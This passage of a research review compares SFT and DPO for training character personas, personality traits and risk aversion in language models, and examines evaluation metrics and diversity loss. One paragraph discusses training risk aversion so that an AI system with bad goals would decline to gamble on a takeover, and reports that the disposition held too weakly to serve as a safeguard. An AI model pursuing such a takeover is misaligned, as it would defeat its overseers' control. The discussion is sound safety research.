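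Judge models have biases unrelated to the character. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that models rate replies from their own model family higher, which is a problem when GPT-4o judges a model trained on GPT-4o's text. A judge may also rate whichever option comes first higher, so PersonaEval shuffles its candidates. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer reply can contain more characterisation as well as more padding. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* adds a length penalty in training, where a language model supplies the reward.

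The instructions to a judge can also be poor. In a rating prompt from *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), the judge weighs seven factors, including consistency, plot progression and safety, but returns a single number, which can't show which factor improved. The prompt also gives the scale as 1 to 10 and then requires an integer from 0 to 9.

### Coherence

The oldest automatic measures of coherence compare a reply with a reference reply given by a person. BLEU-1 is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for replies that are too short. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. Suppose the reference answer to an invitation to go riding is "Yes, I love horses". "No, I hate horses" shares two of its four words with the reference and gets a BLEU-1 of 0.5. "Sure, what time should we leave?" gets zero, although it is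 a good answer. Tang and colleagues defend word overlap as an indirect measure of coherence, but researchers have gradually moved away from it because, as Zhou and colleagues note, role-play has many possible correct replies.

Overlap scores also rise when a model writes like the people who made the dataset. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ConvAI2 with its profiles, its BLEU-1 was 54.6, compared with 7.2 for the original model with the profile in its prompt. But its strict score for agreement with the profile was lower, at 18.7 compared with 22.3. Fine-tuning probably taught the model the crowdworkers' short, casual style, which would raise overlap without making the model better at using its profile.

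An entailment model can check a reply against the conversation. It should catch a reply that denies something both speakers have just agreed on. But it can miss an irrelevant reply that contradicts nothing, such as "My printer is broken" in response to an invitation to go riding.

LLM judges can recognise irrelevant replies, but Mai and Carson-Berndsen (2024), in *Improving Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models with Possibility Exploration Fine-Tuning*, found that judges gave high coherence scores to safe replies and lower scores to unusual replies that still made sense. A method that makes a character blander could therefore appear to make it more coherent. Mai and Carson-Berndsen stopped averaging the scores and instead counted the replies that both GPT-4o and Llama 3 rated below 6 out of 10.

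A judge can also compare whole dialogues. *CPO* (2025) does this with CharacterArena, in which each pair of models goes through 50 simulated conversations of 15 turns. Whole dialogues can expose repetition that a single reply would not. The comparison shows which model is better but not whether either is good, and the judge may prefer a dialogue for reasons other than coherence.

Consistency and coherence need separate scores. A chatbot that answers every message with "I love horses", a statement from its profile, would score perfectly on a strict entailment measure because every reply expresses the profile and none contradicts it, but it couldn't hold a conversation.

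### Diversity

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of replies, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. The replies "i like fish" and "i like dogs" contain six words, of which four are different, so Distinct-1 is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. They contain four word pairs, of which three are different ("i like", "like fish" and "like dogs"), so Distinct-2 is 3/4 = 0.75.

Distinct-n does not measure meaning. The nonsense replies "Purple seven under" and "spoon cloud rapidly" score 1.0 on both versions. The score also depends on the amount of text. "I like fish" scores 1.0 on its own, and adding a second, different reply lowers the score. Longer replies and larger sets repeat more common words, so Distinct-n scores are only comparable between similar amounts of text.

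The choice of which replies to measure for diversity can reverse a result. This happened when Tang and colleagues compared their model with GPT-2, first across the whole test set and then across five replies to the same message. Repeated replies to one message are a better test of whether a model can respond in more than one way, because some of the variety across a test set comes from the messages.

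Mai and Carson-Berndsen measured variety in meaning as one minus the average similarity between pairs of replies to the same message, using embeddings that represent what each reply means. Mistral 7B, sampled at a high temperature to make its word choices more random, had a higher Distinct-2 than a version fine-tuned to give varied answers (0.547 against 0.484). But its variety in meaning was much lower (0.383 against 0.530), because its replies mostly expressed similar ideas in different words. Embedding distance also doesn't distinguish sense from nonsense, so it needs to be used with a coherence score.

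Entropy can measure diversity when answers fall into categories. It is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each category. If a model invents ten people and places nine in the United States and one in India, the entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split between the two countries. When Mai and Carson-Berndsen had Mistral 7B play a random person in 300 conversations, over 75% of its characters lived in the United States. Entropy depends on how the researcher defines the categories, and it treats every pair of categories as equally different.

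### Variety of voice and variety of content

A persona should make some of a chatbot's answers less varied. Mai and Carson-Berndsen give an example in which a chatbot offers five answers to a question about its job, including software developer, teacher and owner of a small bakery. This variety is useful if the chatbot has no set persona. But if its character already has a job, at least four of the answers contradict the persona, so the entropy for that question should be zero.

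A persona should also limit variety of voice, but not variety of content. A sarcastic assistant should sound sarcastic in every conversation, so its tone and favourite expressions will recur. If ten people ask it what to give their father for his birthday, it should still be able to suggest ten different presents.

Distinct-n does not separate repetition of style from repetition of content. Putting the catchphrase "by jove" in front of "i like fish" and "i like dogs" lowers Distinct-1 from 0.67 to 0.60 and Distinct-2 from 0.75 to 0.63, although the content is as varied as before. A persona classifier would probably recognise the character more easily in the new replies. A drop in Distinct-n after persona training could therefore mean that the model has learned the character's voice, that its content has become less varied, or both.

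One way to check whether persona training has made a model's replies less varied in content is to have another language model restate each reply in plain, neutral prose, then measure the embedding distance between the restatements. If the distance is as large as it was before training, the persona has changed the style of the replies without making their content less varied. The restating model could remove real differences or introduce new ones, so a person would need to check a sample.

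## What do direct comparisons on characters and personality traits show?

Five studies compared SFT and DPO on the same language models. Two taught models to play characters from a written profile, two taught personality traits or moods, and one taught a cautious attitude to risk. DPO did better on the characters, SFT did better on risk, and the two scored about the same on personality questionnaires. Most of the studies changed more than the loss, so part of each gap may come from the training text, the tuning or how the researchers scored the replies.

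### Replies with and without the profile

In Ji and colleagues' Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning (PCL), the model being trained writes both replies in every DPO pair. It writes the chosen reply with the character's profile in its prompt and the rejected reply with the profile left blank, so nobody has to label anything. After each pass through the data, the model writes a new set of pairs.

Before each reply, the model also writes and answers five questions about the character and the conversation. In one training example, the character is Chen Jinmo, a fishmonger and assassin whose former boss tells him that a man named Li Hongwei is awake. The questions cover who the two men are, why the boss would bring this up and how Chen feels about him. According to the answers, Chen would stay cautious and try to learn more, and in his reply he asks about the man's condition. Small models often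 failed to follow this format, so Ji and colleagues first ran SFT on 1,000 examples that a GPT model had written.

The SFT baseline was trained on different text, the last line of each dialogue in CharacterEval's training set, and used no self-questioning in training or at test time. The two versions therefore differ in the loss, the target replies and whether the model questions itself about the character before replying.

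CharacterRM, the benchmark's reward model, scored the replies out of 5. In the table, "fit to character" is the average of five metrics, such as whether the reply gets the character's knowledge right, and "self-consistency" means that replies don't contradict one another:

| Model | Training | Fit to character | Self-consistency | Coherence | Expression diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | None (prompt only) | 2.70 | 3.33 | 3.39 | 2.10 |
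| | SFT | 2.74 | 3.28 | 3.44 | 1.95 |
| | PCL | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.46 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-7B | None (prompt only) | 2.54 | 3.23 | 3.56 | 2.05 |
| | SFT | 2.55 | 3.24 | 3.60 | 1.87 |
| | PCL | 2.62 | 3.22 | 3.74 | 1.86 |
| CharacterGLM-6B | None (prompt only) | 1.81 | 2.50 | 2.67 | 1.38 |
| | SFT | 1.95 | 2.72 | 2.77 | 1.37 |
| | PCL | 2.08 | 2.91 | 3.16 | 1.51 |

PCL beat SFT on fit to character and coherence for all three models. It improved self-consistency only for CharacterGLM, the weakest of the three. The other two models contradicted themselves about as much after PCL as after SFT, and neither method clearly improved on the untrained versions. Both methods made those two models less expressive.

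Much of the improvement in fit came from characters bringing up more of what they know. For Baichuan2, the score for showing relevant knowledge rose from 1.81 without training to 2.12 with SFT and 2.27 with PCL. The score for stage directions in brackets fell from 2.84 to 2.51 with SFT and 2.45 with PCL. Ji and colleagues suggest that the training signal for such behaviour is only implicit, and that a model would need more information about the character's surroundings to get it right.

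They also tested the self-questioning and the DPO stage separately. Averaging the scores for character, conversation and attractiveness gives:

| | Baichuan2-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2.934 | 2.849 |
| SFT | 2.959 | 2.843 |
| Self-questioning without DPO | 2.975 | 2.863 |
| DPO without self-questioning | 2.974 | 2.890 |
| Both | 3.027 | 2.941 |

Without the self-questioning, DPO's lead over SFT on the five-point scale shrinks to 0.015 points on one model and 0.047 on the other. These differences are tiny, and the tables include no margins of error. Self-questioning can also help without training. When Ji and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to question itself, its self-consistency rose from 3.34 to 3.55 and its coherence from 3.67 to 3.80. A fairer baseline would have been an SFT model that also questions itself before answering.

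The human ratings did not include SFT, so they don't settle whether PCL works better than SFT. Ten researchers and interns at the company made 500 choices between each PCL model and its untrained version. They preferred the trained Qwen in 303 cases and the untrained one in 60. The result for Baichuan2 was closer, at 262 to 195. A test on 17 characters absent from training also did not include SFT. PCL raised Qwen's average score on these characters from 2.849 to 2.908, about two thirds of its gain on familiar characters, so the model had learned something about using profiles in general.

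### A human reply against the model's own

Li and colleagues' Persona-Aware Alignment framework (PAL) allows a closer comparison because one version replaces DPO with ordinary training on the same human replies.

PAL trains a model in two stages. The first stage is SFT on about 66,000 PersonaChat examples, which teaches the model both to write the next reply and to pick out the profile sentence that the reply needs, or indicate that it needs none. The second stage is DPO on 6,500 further examples. The chosen reply is the crowdworker's, and the rejected one is what the first-stage model writes when given the conversation without the profile. After training, the model first selects a profile sentence and then writes a reply from a prompt that highlights it.

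Li and colleagues removed or replaced one stage at a time. Agreement is their classifier's score for expressing the profile without contradicting it:

| Training | GPT-2 agreement | GPT-2 BLEU-1 | Llama 3.1 8B agreement | Llama 3.1 8B BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.521 | 14.5 | 0.641 | 22.0 |
| First stage, then SFT on human replies | 0.476 | 14.2 | 0.442 | 19.3 |
| First stage, then DPO | 0.811 | 17.1 | 0.909 | 25.1 |
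| DPO without the first stage | 0.391 | 16.0 | 0.625 | 5.6 |

GPT-2 followed the same pattern as Llama, with DPO raising agreement and more SFT lowering it. DPO did not make the replies less varied. Llama's replies scored 7.27 on an entropy measure of diversity after DPO, compared with 7.12 after the first stage alone and 5.73 after more SFT. (Entropy can mislead, though. One rival method scored higher than PAL on GPT-2 because its output was full of strange symbols.)

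Llama's SFT result looks suspicious. More training on human replies from PersonaChat should make a model's replies more like the human replies in the PersonaChat test, but Llama's overlap with them fell from 22.0 to 19.3 on BLEU-1 and from 23.8 to 17.0 on ROUGE-L. Overfitting or poorly chosen settings could explain this. GPT-2's overlap scores barely changed in the same test, so its gap between SFT and DPO (0.476 against 0.811) is better evidence than Llama's.

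Even that gap may overstate what DPO does for a persona. Li and colleagues used the agreement score on a validation set to decide when to stop DPO training, so they tuned DPO for the same measure on which it won. Also, crowdworkers wrote the chosen replies but not the rejected ones, so a model can tell the two apart by whether they sound like a crowdworker as well as by whether they use the profile. The rise in word overlap suggests that the models learned some of the crowdworkers' style too. A similar mismatch between writers did harm in the safety experiments of *More is Less*, but it may have helped in PAL because replies score higher on its tests when they sound like the crowdworkers.

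People noticed less of a difference than the classifier did. Two annotators rated 100 replies per system from 1 to 3:

| Model and training | Agreement score | Persona consistency (human) | Coherence (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.173 | 1.14 | 2.27 |
| GPT-2, PAL | 0.811 | 2.27 | 2.37 |
| DialoGPT, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.125 | 1.96 | 2.12 |
| DialoGPT, PAL | 0.585 | 2.00 | 2.43 |

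On DialoGPT, the automatic score more than quadrupled, but annotators saw almost no change in persona consistency, though they did find the replies more coherent. For Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues' baseline was prompt tuning, which trains a small number of added parameters. PAL raised the human rating for persona consistency from 2.69 to 2.82 and left coherence almost unchanged, at 2.49 compared with 2.45.

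PAL's agreement score also drops when the profiles use different words. With PersonaChat's reworded profiles, the Llama model's score fell from 0.909 to 0.625, though the prompt-tuned version's score also fell, from 0.642 to 0.466. The models evidently learned, in part, to reuse the profile's wording.

### High and low levels of a trait

A profile gives a model facts to mention. A personality trait has to show in how the model says things, so it needs different training text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, produced such text for the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. (They are a different group from the one behind PAL.)

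They started with 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their writers' trait scores and trained a Llama 3 8B model for each trait to write like people at either end of the scale. They then used this "expert" to influence an ordinary model as it wrote dialogue. At every token, the program added the two models' scores together before turning them into probabilities:

combined score = ordinary model's score + γ × expert's score

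A larger γ gives the expert more influence. For each of 10,000 everyday scenes, the method produced one reply from someone high in a trait and one from someone low in it. With five traits, that makes 100,000 short dialogues.

This comparison of SFT and DPO is unusually well matched because both methods learn from the same target replies. To train a model high in openness, SFT imitates the replies of the high-openness speaker. DPO uses those replies as the chosen ones and the low-openness replies to the same scenes as the rejected ones. The two replies in each pair also share a topic and a writer, so they have few of the accidental differences that can mislead DPO.

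Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 3 and gave them two personality questionnaires, with answers from 1 to 5. The figures below average the five traits. A good result is close to 5 when the target is a high level and close to 1 when the target is a low level:

| Model and questionnaire | Target | Prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Big Five Inventory | High | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
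| | Low | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 8B, IPIP-NEO | High | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| | Low | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 70B, Big Five Inventory | High | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Low | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 70B, IPIP-NEO | High | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| | Low | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A direct comparison of SFT and DPO on personality traits found no substantial difference between them. On the 8B model, each method beat the other on one of the low-trait tests. On the 70B model, a prompt alone already brought most scores near the end of the scale, which left little room for a difference.

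The questionnaires are also an easy test. The trained models still received an instruction naming the trait and its level, as they had in training, so the test doesn't show whether the trait would hold without a prompt. Han and colleagues showed that such an instruction can greatly change a model's questionnaire answers while barely changing its behaviour.

In two further tests beyond the questionnaires, DPO was better at reproducing the language associated with each trait in new scenes, while SFT came closer to how traits correlate in people.

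The clearest difference was in reasoning. The 70B model took tests in mathematics, common sense, social reasoning, factual accuracy and general knowledge while it had each trait:

| | High trait levels | Low trait levels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 49.7 | 50.1 |
| SFT | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| DPO | 48.3 | 53.4 |

The same model with no trait scored 54.5. SFT probably didn't make it better at reasoning, since the training data was casual conversation. Its common-sense score rose from 53.7 to almost 80, which looks more like a change in how it set out its answers than in what it knew.

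Some of the DPO model's drops in score could be due to its expressing the trait more strongly. With high neuroticism, its mathematics score fell to 22.1 and the prompted model's fell to 29.1, while the SFT model's stayed at 59.4. An anxious character might well do badly on a mathematics test, so the two methods that expressed the trait most strongly would lose the most. But this can't explain every drop. With high agreeableness, the DPO model's general reasoning score fell from 54.0 to 34.9, while the prompted model still scored 50.7. Here DPO seems to have damaged an ability that the trait needn't affect, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO can make a model worse at problems with a right answer.

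For an assistant, this would be a reason to prefer SFT, or at least to test the model's abilities after DPO. It could matter less for a fictional character, and a convincingly neurotic character might even be expected to do worse on tests.

### Questionnaires against behaviour

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, tested traits with more than questionnaires. They compared SFT and DPO with prompting and with activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it writes. They first work out a direction in that state, for example by subtracting the average state on text without a trait from the average state on text with it. While the model generates text, the program adds this direction, v, to the internal state h at each token:

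h → h + β · v / ‖v‖

Dividing by the length of v means that the number β alone sets the strength. The weights stay the same, so a developer can switch the trait off or change its strength at any time.

Any of these methods can make a model's text incoherent if applied too strongly. Such text might still sound angry and so pass a careless test. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate the fluency of each set-up's text from 1 to 5, and further analyzed only the set-ups that averaged at least 4. They also reported coherence.

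Most of their detailed results are about emotions, which are passing moods and not a stable persona. The table shows representative set-ups for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One test counted how often GPT-4o recognised the intended emotion in open-ended answers. Another asked the model to pick its current feeling from a list:

| Method | Emotion in open answers | Correct choice from list | Fluency | Coherence |
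|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt with examples | 87% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Steering two middle layers | 75% | 99% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| SFT | 74% | 47% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 58% | 34% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

SFT did better than DPO on every measure, but the two models trained on different text. The SFT model trained on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, while the DPO model trained on human-written posts labeled with emotions. The researchers picked representative configurations from more than 15,000 they tried across all their methods, so the table compares a good SFT set-up with a good DPO set-up and can't show how much of the difference comes from the loss function.

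As training went on, SFT strengthened the emotion fairly smoothly and the text stayed good, while DPO changed the results unpredictably and consistently made the text worse. A developer who wants a slightly melancholy character would therefore find SFT much easier to adjust. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report the same broad pattern on the other three models they tested, which had between 4 and 70 billion parameters.

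The personality comparison measured extraversion in three ways. The first was a multiple-choice questionnaire. In the second, the model said what it would do in a described situation, and GPT-4o rated the answer. The third used a classifier trained on essays by people with known personalities to judge the style of the model's writing. SFT and DPO both did well on the questionnaire and poorly on the other two. Prompting with examples and steering the middle layers changed what the model said it would do, and its writing style, far more than SFT or DPO did.

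The training data likely explains this. For personality, the researchers used statements that express a trait or its absence, much like questionnaire items. Whichever loss is used, a model trained on these statements learns to agree with "I enjoy parties" but gets no examples of how an extravert would answer an email. The BIG5-CHAT models were trained on replies in everyday scenes, which may be why DPO reproduced the language of each trait well there.

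The two studies also disagree about prompting. In *BIG5-CHAT*, training worked better than prompting, and showing the 70B model ten example dialogues worked worse than describing the trait. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, prompting with examples was among the best methods. But it exaggerated the trait so much that almost every answer in the situational test got the most extraverted rating possible. That would count as a success on a questionnaire, but most extraverts don't act extraverted in every situation.

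### Does a trained disposition hold in new situations?

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether a disposition learned in one setting carries over to a very different one. As a safety measure, they wanted models to be averse to risk when money or other resources are at stake. An AI system with bad goals might still accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people if it disliked gambling on a takeover. Developers can train it only on small gambles, but the attitude would have to hold when the stakes are enormous.

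The target is exact. An amount of x dollars has the utility

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Consider a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 = 0.684, and a certain payment with the same utility is −100 × ln 0.684, or about $38. The model should prefer the coin flip to a certain $37 but take a certain $39. It shouldn't simply avoid risk, because a 75% chance of $600 is far better than a certain $5 by the same formula.

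The training questions offered prizes of up to $100. For SFT, the model imitated worked answers that reason about these utilities and then choose. For DPO, the same kind of answer was the chosen reply, and the rejected reply came from an agent that cares only about the average payout. Zhang and colleagues then tested Qwen3 8B on choices with astronomically large prizes. The share of questions on which it took the safe option, cooperating, was:

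| Training | Cooperates |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| SFT | 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

The workshop abstract of the same paper gives 65% for SFT and 46% for DPO, so the gap was about the same size in both sets of results. With all of these methods, the model kept some of the disposition despite a huge change in stakes, but even with the best one it took the dangerous gamble far too often for the training to be a safeguard.

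However, the SFT model had more training. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) reused the released data and settings in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* and describe them in full. SFT went through 1,000 examples four times, while DPO went through 600 pairs three times. Both used 16 examples or pairs per update, so SFT made 250 updates and DPO made about 112. Nobody has shown how much of the 18-point gap would remain with equal training.

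The task may also suit SFT because choosing correctly requires a calculation, and SFT trains the model on every step of it. In a DPO pair, both replies work through the same options and differ mainly in their valuation of money. The effects of the shared steps largely cancel, so DPO mostly teaches the model which valuation to favour. Similarly, in Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a model needed a little SFT before DPO could teach it to set out its solutions properly.

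Both methods gave weaker results when the question format changed. Dhoot and colleagues trained four newer models, then tested them with the choice hidden inside a larger task, made through a software tool, described with words such as "likely" instead of numerical probabilities, or presented without a list of options. On the two Qwen models, every version trained with SFT or DPO chose correctly only 46–57% of the time on average. Without a list of options, these models often answered in the template of their training examples and put the whole budget into the gamble, so part of what they had learned was how to answer one type of question.

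As an alternative, Dhoot and colleagues distilled the trait from a written description of a risk-averse character, using open-ended situations without that format. The best distilled versions of the two Qwen models scored 90% and 95% on the same tests. On two models from Google's Gemma family, however, training on worked answers did as well or better.

### Where the results conflict

The five comparisons differ in two ways that could explain much of the disagreement. One is whether SFT and DPO had the same wanted replies. The other is whether DPO came after an SFT stage for the same task or took its place:

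| Study | Same wanted replies? | SFT stage before DPO? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCL | No | Yes | DPO slightly ahead |
| PAL | Yes, in one test | Yes | DPO well ahead on using the profile |
| BIG5-CHAT | Yes | None described | Equal on traits, SFT ahead on reasoning |
| Psychological Steering | No, for emotions | None described | SFT ahead on emotions, both weak on behaviour |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same kind, but fewer for DPO | None described | SFT ahead |

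DPO did best where it followed SFT, and PAL gives some direct evidence that the order matters. In PAL, DPO without SFT first barely raised Llama's agreement score above the untrained model's 0.611. PCL is a partial exception, since DPO gave a small improvement even without the preparatory SFT and self-questioning. The order of the stages isn't the only possible explanation, because PCL and PAL also took their rejected replies from the model being trained, while the other studies used text from elsewhere.

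DPO may appear to work so well on profiles because of how the rejected replies were produced. In both PCL and PAL, the model wrote them without seeing the profile. Training against such replies teaches a model to bring up the profile, which is what PAL's agreement score measures. This helps a model that ignores its persona, but it is less clear that it improves consistency, since PCL barely changed how often its two stronger models contradicted themselves. None of the five studies used negative examples that express the profile but get a fact wrong, the kind that reduced contradictions in the older GPT-2 experiments.

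Tuning is a problem for almost every comparison. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, DPO was more sensitive to the amount of training, so a study that tries one setting per method is likely to underrate DPO. PAL may have the opposite bias, because its DPO run was stopped carefully and its SFT run on Llama was poorly tuned. Zhang and colleagues trained with five random seeds, so the gap they found is unlikely to be luck, but repeating the training doesn't correct for unequal training.

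The judges matter most where the gaps between methods are small or the measure is narrow. PCL leads by hundredths of a point in CharacterRM's scores, and CharacterEval's rankings agreed poorly with people's in CharacterBench's tests. Scores on the questionnaires in *BIG5-CHAT* left almost no room for one method to beat another. Zhang and colleagues needed no judge of quality because each of their questions has a right answer. Their comparison shows the clearest win for SFT, but it uses the task least like a conversation.

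The studies agree more about coherence than about personas. SFT never reduced coherence much. DPO maintained or slightly improved it in PCL and PAL, where it followed SFT, but lowered it in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, where it was applied without that SFT step. This is a reason to use DPO after SFT rather than instead of it, although a firm answer would require an experiment that gives both methods the same conversations, number of updates and tuning effort.

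## Which objective costs more diversity?

In theory, DPO should reduce diversity more than SFT, because SFT pushes a model to cover everything in its training data, while preference training concentrates probability on the replies that score best. Measurements on recent models only partly support this. SFT often causes the larger drop, because its data is less varied than what the model could already write.

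### How a mild preference becomes a near-certainty

The best model under the RLHF objective gives each reply its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that everything adds up to one. The rescaling cancels when comparing two replies:

new odds = reference odds × exp(reward gap / β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 between two replies means that a judge picks the better one 73% of the time. With that gap, the objective multiplies the odds of the better reply over the worse one by 2.7 at a β of 1, and by about 22,000 at a β of 0.1, a common setting for DPO. At the lower β, it therefore turns a preference that a judge would reverse about one time in four into a near-certainty.

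Suppose someone asks the horse-loving chatbot about its weekend, and it has three possible replies, all in character: it went riding, cleaned the stables, or watched show jumping. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, so close that a judge comparing two adjacent replies would choose almost at random. The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which is 3 when all the replies are equally likely and 1 when one reply has all the probability.

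| | Riding | Stables | Show jumping | Effective number of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 2.9 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 2.1 |
| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

If the rewards were equal, the replies would keep their reference proportions at any β. This preserves the reference model's variety but can't restore variety it has already lost. If earlier training made the riding reply a hundred times as likely as the others, it would remain a hundred times as likely.

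A higher β protects variety, but Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that it also keeps the model close to a reference model that fits people's preferences less well.

Researchers often explain the difference between the two objectives by the direction of the KL divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls SFT mode-covering because it minimizes forward KL, and reinforcement learning mode-seeking because it minimizes reverse KL. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that this intuition doesn't carry over simply to training with a reward and a KL penalty, where the reward, the reference model and β together determine the target. With a weak penalty, the target tends to be concentrated whichever direction the penalty uses, as in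 the last row of the table. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, and the KL penalty only counteracts it.

When a model can't copy its target distribution exactly, training it to cover the whole target can make more of its output invalid. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with bigram models, which choose each token by looking only at the one before. Training with a reward for valid output and a β of 0.02 made 99.6% of the output valid, but the output's entropy collapsed, and the forward KL from the target distribution to the model averaged 5.86. Fitting the same kind of model by forward KL lowered that average to 0.95, but only 43% of the output was valid. A role-playing model trained to cover every way of being in character may likewise give more out-of-character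 replies.

All of this describes training that reaches its optimum. A real DPO run makes a limited number of updates on a fixed set of pairs, so we need experiments to measure how much variety it removes.

### One reply for every message

SFT reproduces the frequencies in its data, but most fine-tuning datasets contain only one reply to each message, so the loss is lowest when that reply has a probability of one. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of training on "I like coffee", which makes "tea" less likely even though it would fit equally well. The loss keeps pushing "tea" down even after "coffee" is the more likely word. Pre-training uses the same loss but reduces diversity less, because its much larger dataset also includes many people saying they like tea.

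"Mode-covering" therefore means covering only the new data. According to the textbook, SFT can also cause forgetting because it covers its new target by pulling probability away from what the model could do before, whereas reinforcement learning can leave more of that intact.

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) measured how fine-tuning affected the diversity of answers from six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with example answers, and answered the same short prompts repeatedly. Self-BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases the answers to one prompt share, rose from an average of 16 to 44 out of 100. An LLM judge's rating of the answers' quality also rose, from 3.6 to 4.1 out of 5.

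On short stories, overlap also rose for five of the six models. The exception was Qwen3 8B, which had already been through post-training. Before fine-tuning, it kept trying to reason step by step, which made its original answers unusually repetitive. In general, comparing a model before and after SFT can't show how much diversity SFT removes if the model had already lost its variety.

### Where in post-training the loss occurs

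The best-known early comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), tested SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B on summarizing Reddit posts and following instructions, sampling 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs. The RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their outputs for any one input were much less varied. On some measures, even their outputs for different inputs were more alike. This fits the theory, but the RLHF models were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model, not by DPO. Each had also already been through SFT, so the comparison doesn't show how much diversity SFT itself had removed.

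*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* examined SFT and reward-based training separately and found that they had different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its finished outputs.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give the most detailed answer so far. They used Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage of training. There are two main versions. Think reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table shows how much of the pre-trained model's diversity remained after each stage:

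| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

SFT accounts for the largest loss of diversity in both rows. DPO lowered diversity by only 4 points in Think, which had little left, but by 23 points in Instruct, more than a third of what remained after SFT. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, DPO made the answers slightly more varied.

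The difference between the two SFT figures probably comes from the data. Think trained on about 2.3 million examples written by only two teacher models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's SFT stage also started from Think's SFT model, so a second round of the same loss on broader data raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the original. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that some of that recovery may come from retraining a collapsed model, whatever the data. They advise against distilling from just one or two teachers when variety matters, but persona datasets often come from one teacher model playing the character from one description.

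Six other versions went from pre-training to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO, and kept 93% of the diversity on average. They were also much less capable, getting 50–61% of answers right at the first attempt on a school mathematics test, compared with 93% for Think.

Some of the drop in diversity is desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following exact instructions. Similarly, persona training should remove out-of-character replies without reducing the variety of in-character ones, but a single diversity score combines both losses.

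The loss of diversity was also hard to notice. From the pre-trained model to the finished Think model, a measure of varied phrasing in creative writing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories were equivalent to about 2.6 different ones, down from 6.9. Even so, a judge preferred the trained model's stories more than 97% of the time.

The results on contested questions are more worrying for personas. In conversations about values, Think lost 78% of its variety in meaning, yet its answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, as measured by an entailment model. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a real range of opinions or incoherence, but either would be a failure in a character with fixed convictions.

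### SFT and DPO from the same starting point

In Olmo 3, DPO always came after SFT, so the table can't show what each would do alone. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with either SFT or DPO. The task was to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and a job, in a strict format. In SFT, the model trained on its own correctly formatted answers. In DPO, the chosen reply was the same kind of answer and the rejected reply was a badly formatted one.

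Diversity here is the number of different names, cities or jobs divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three categories. In the "online" rows, the model kept generating new training examples during training. The section on remedies explains DivPO, a variant of DPO that produces more diverse answers.

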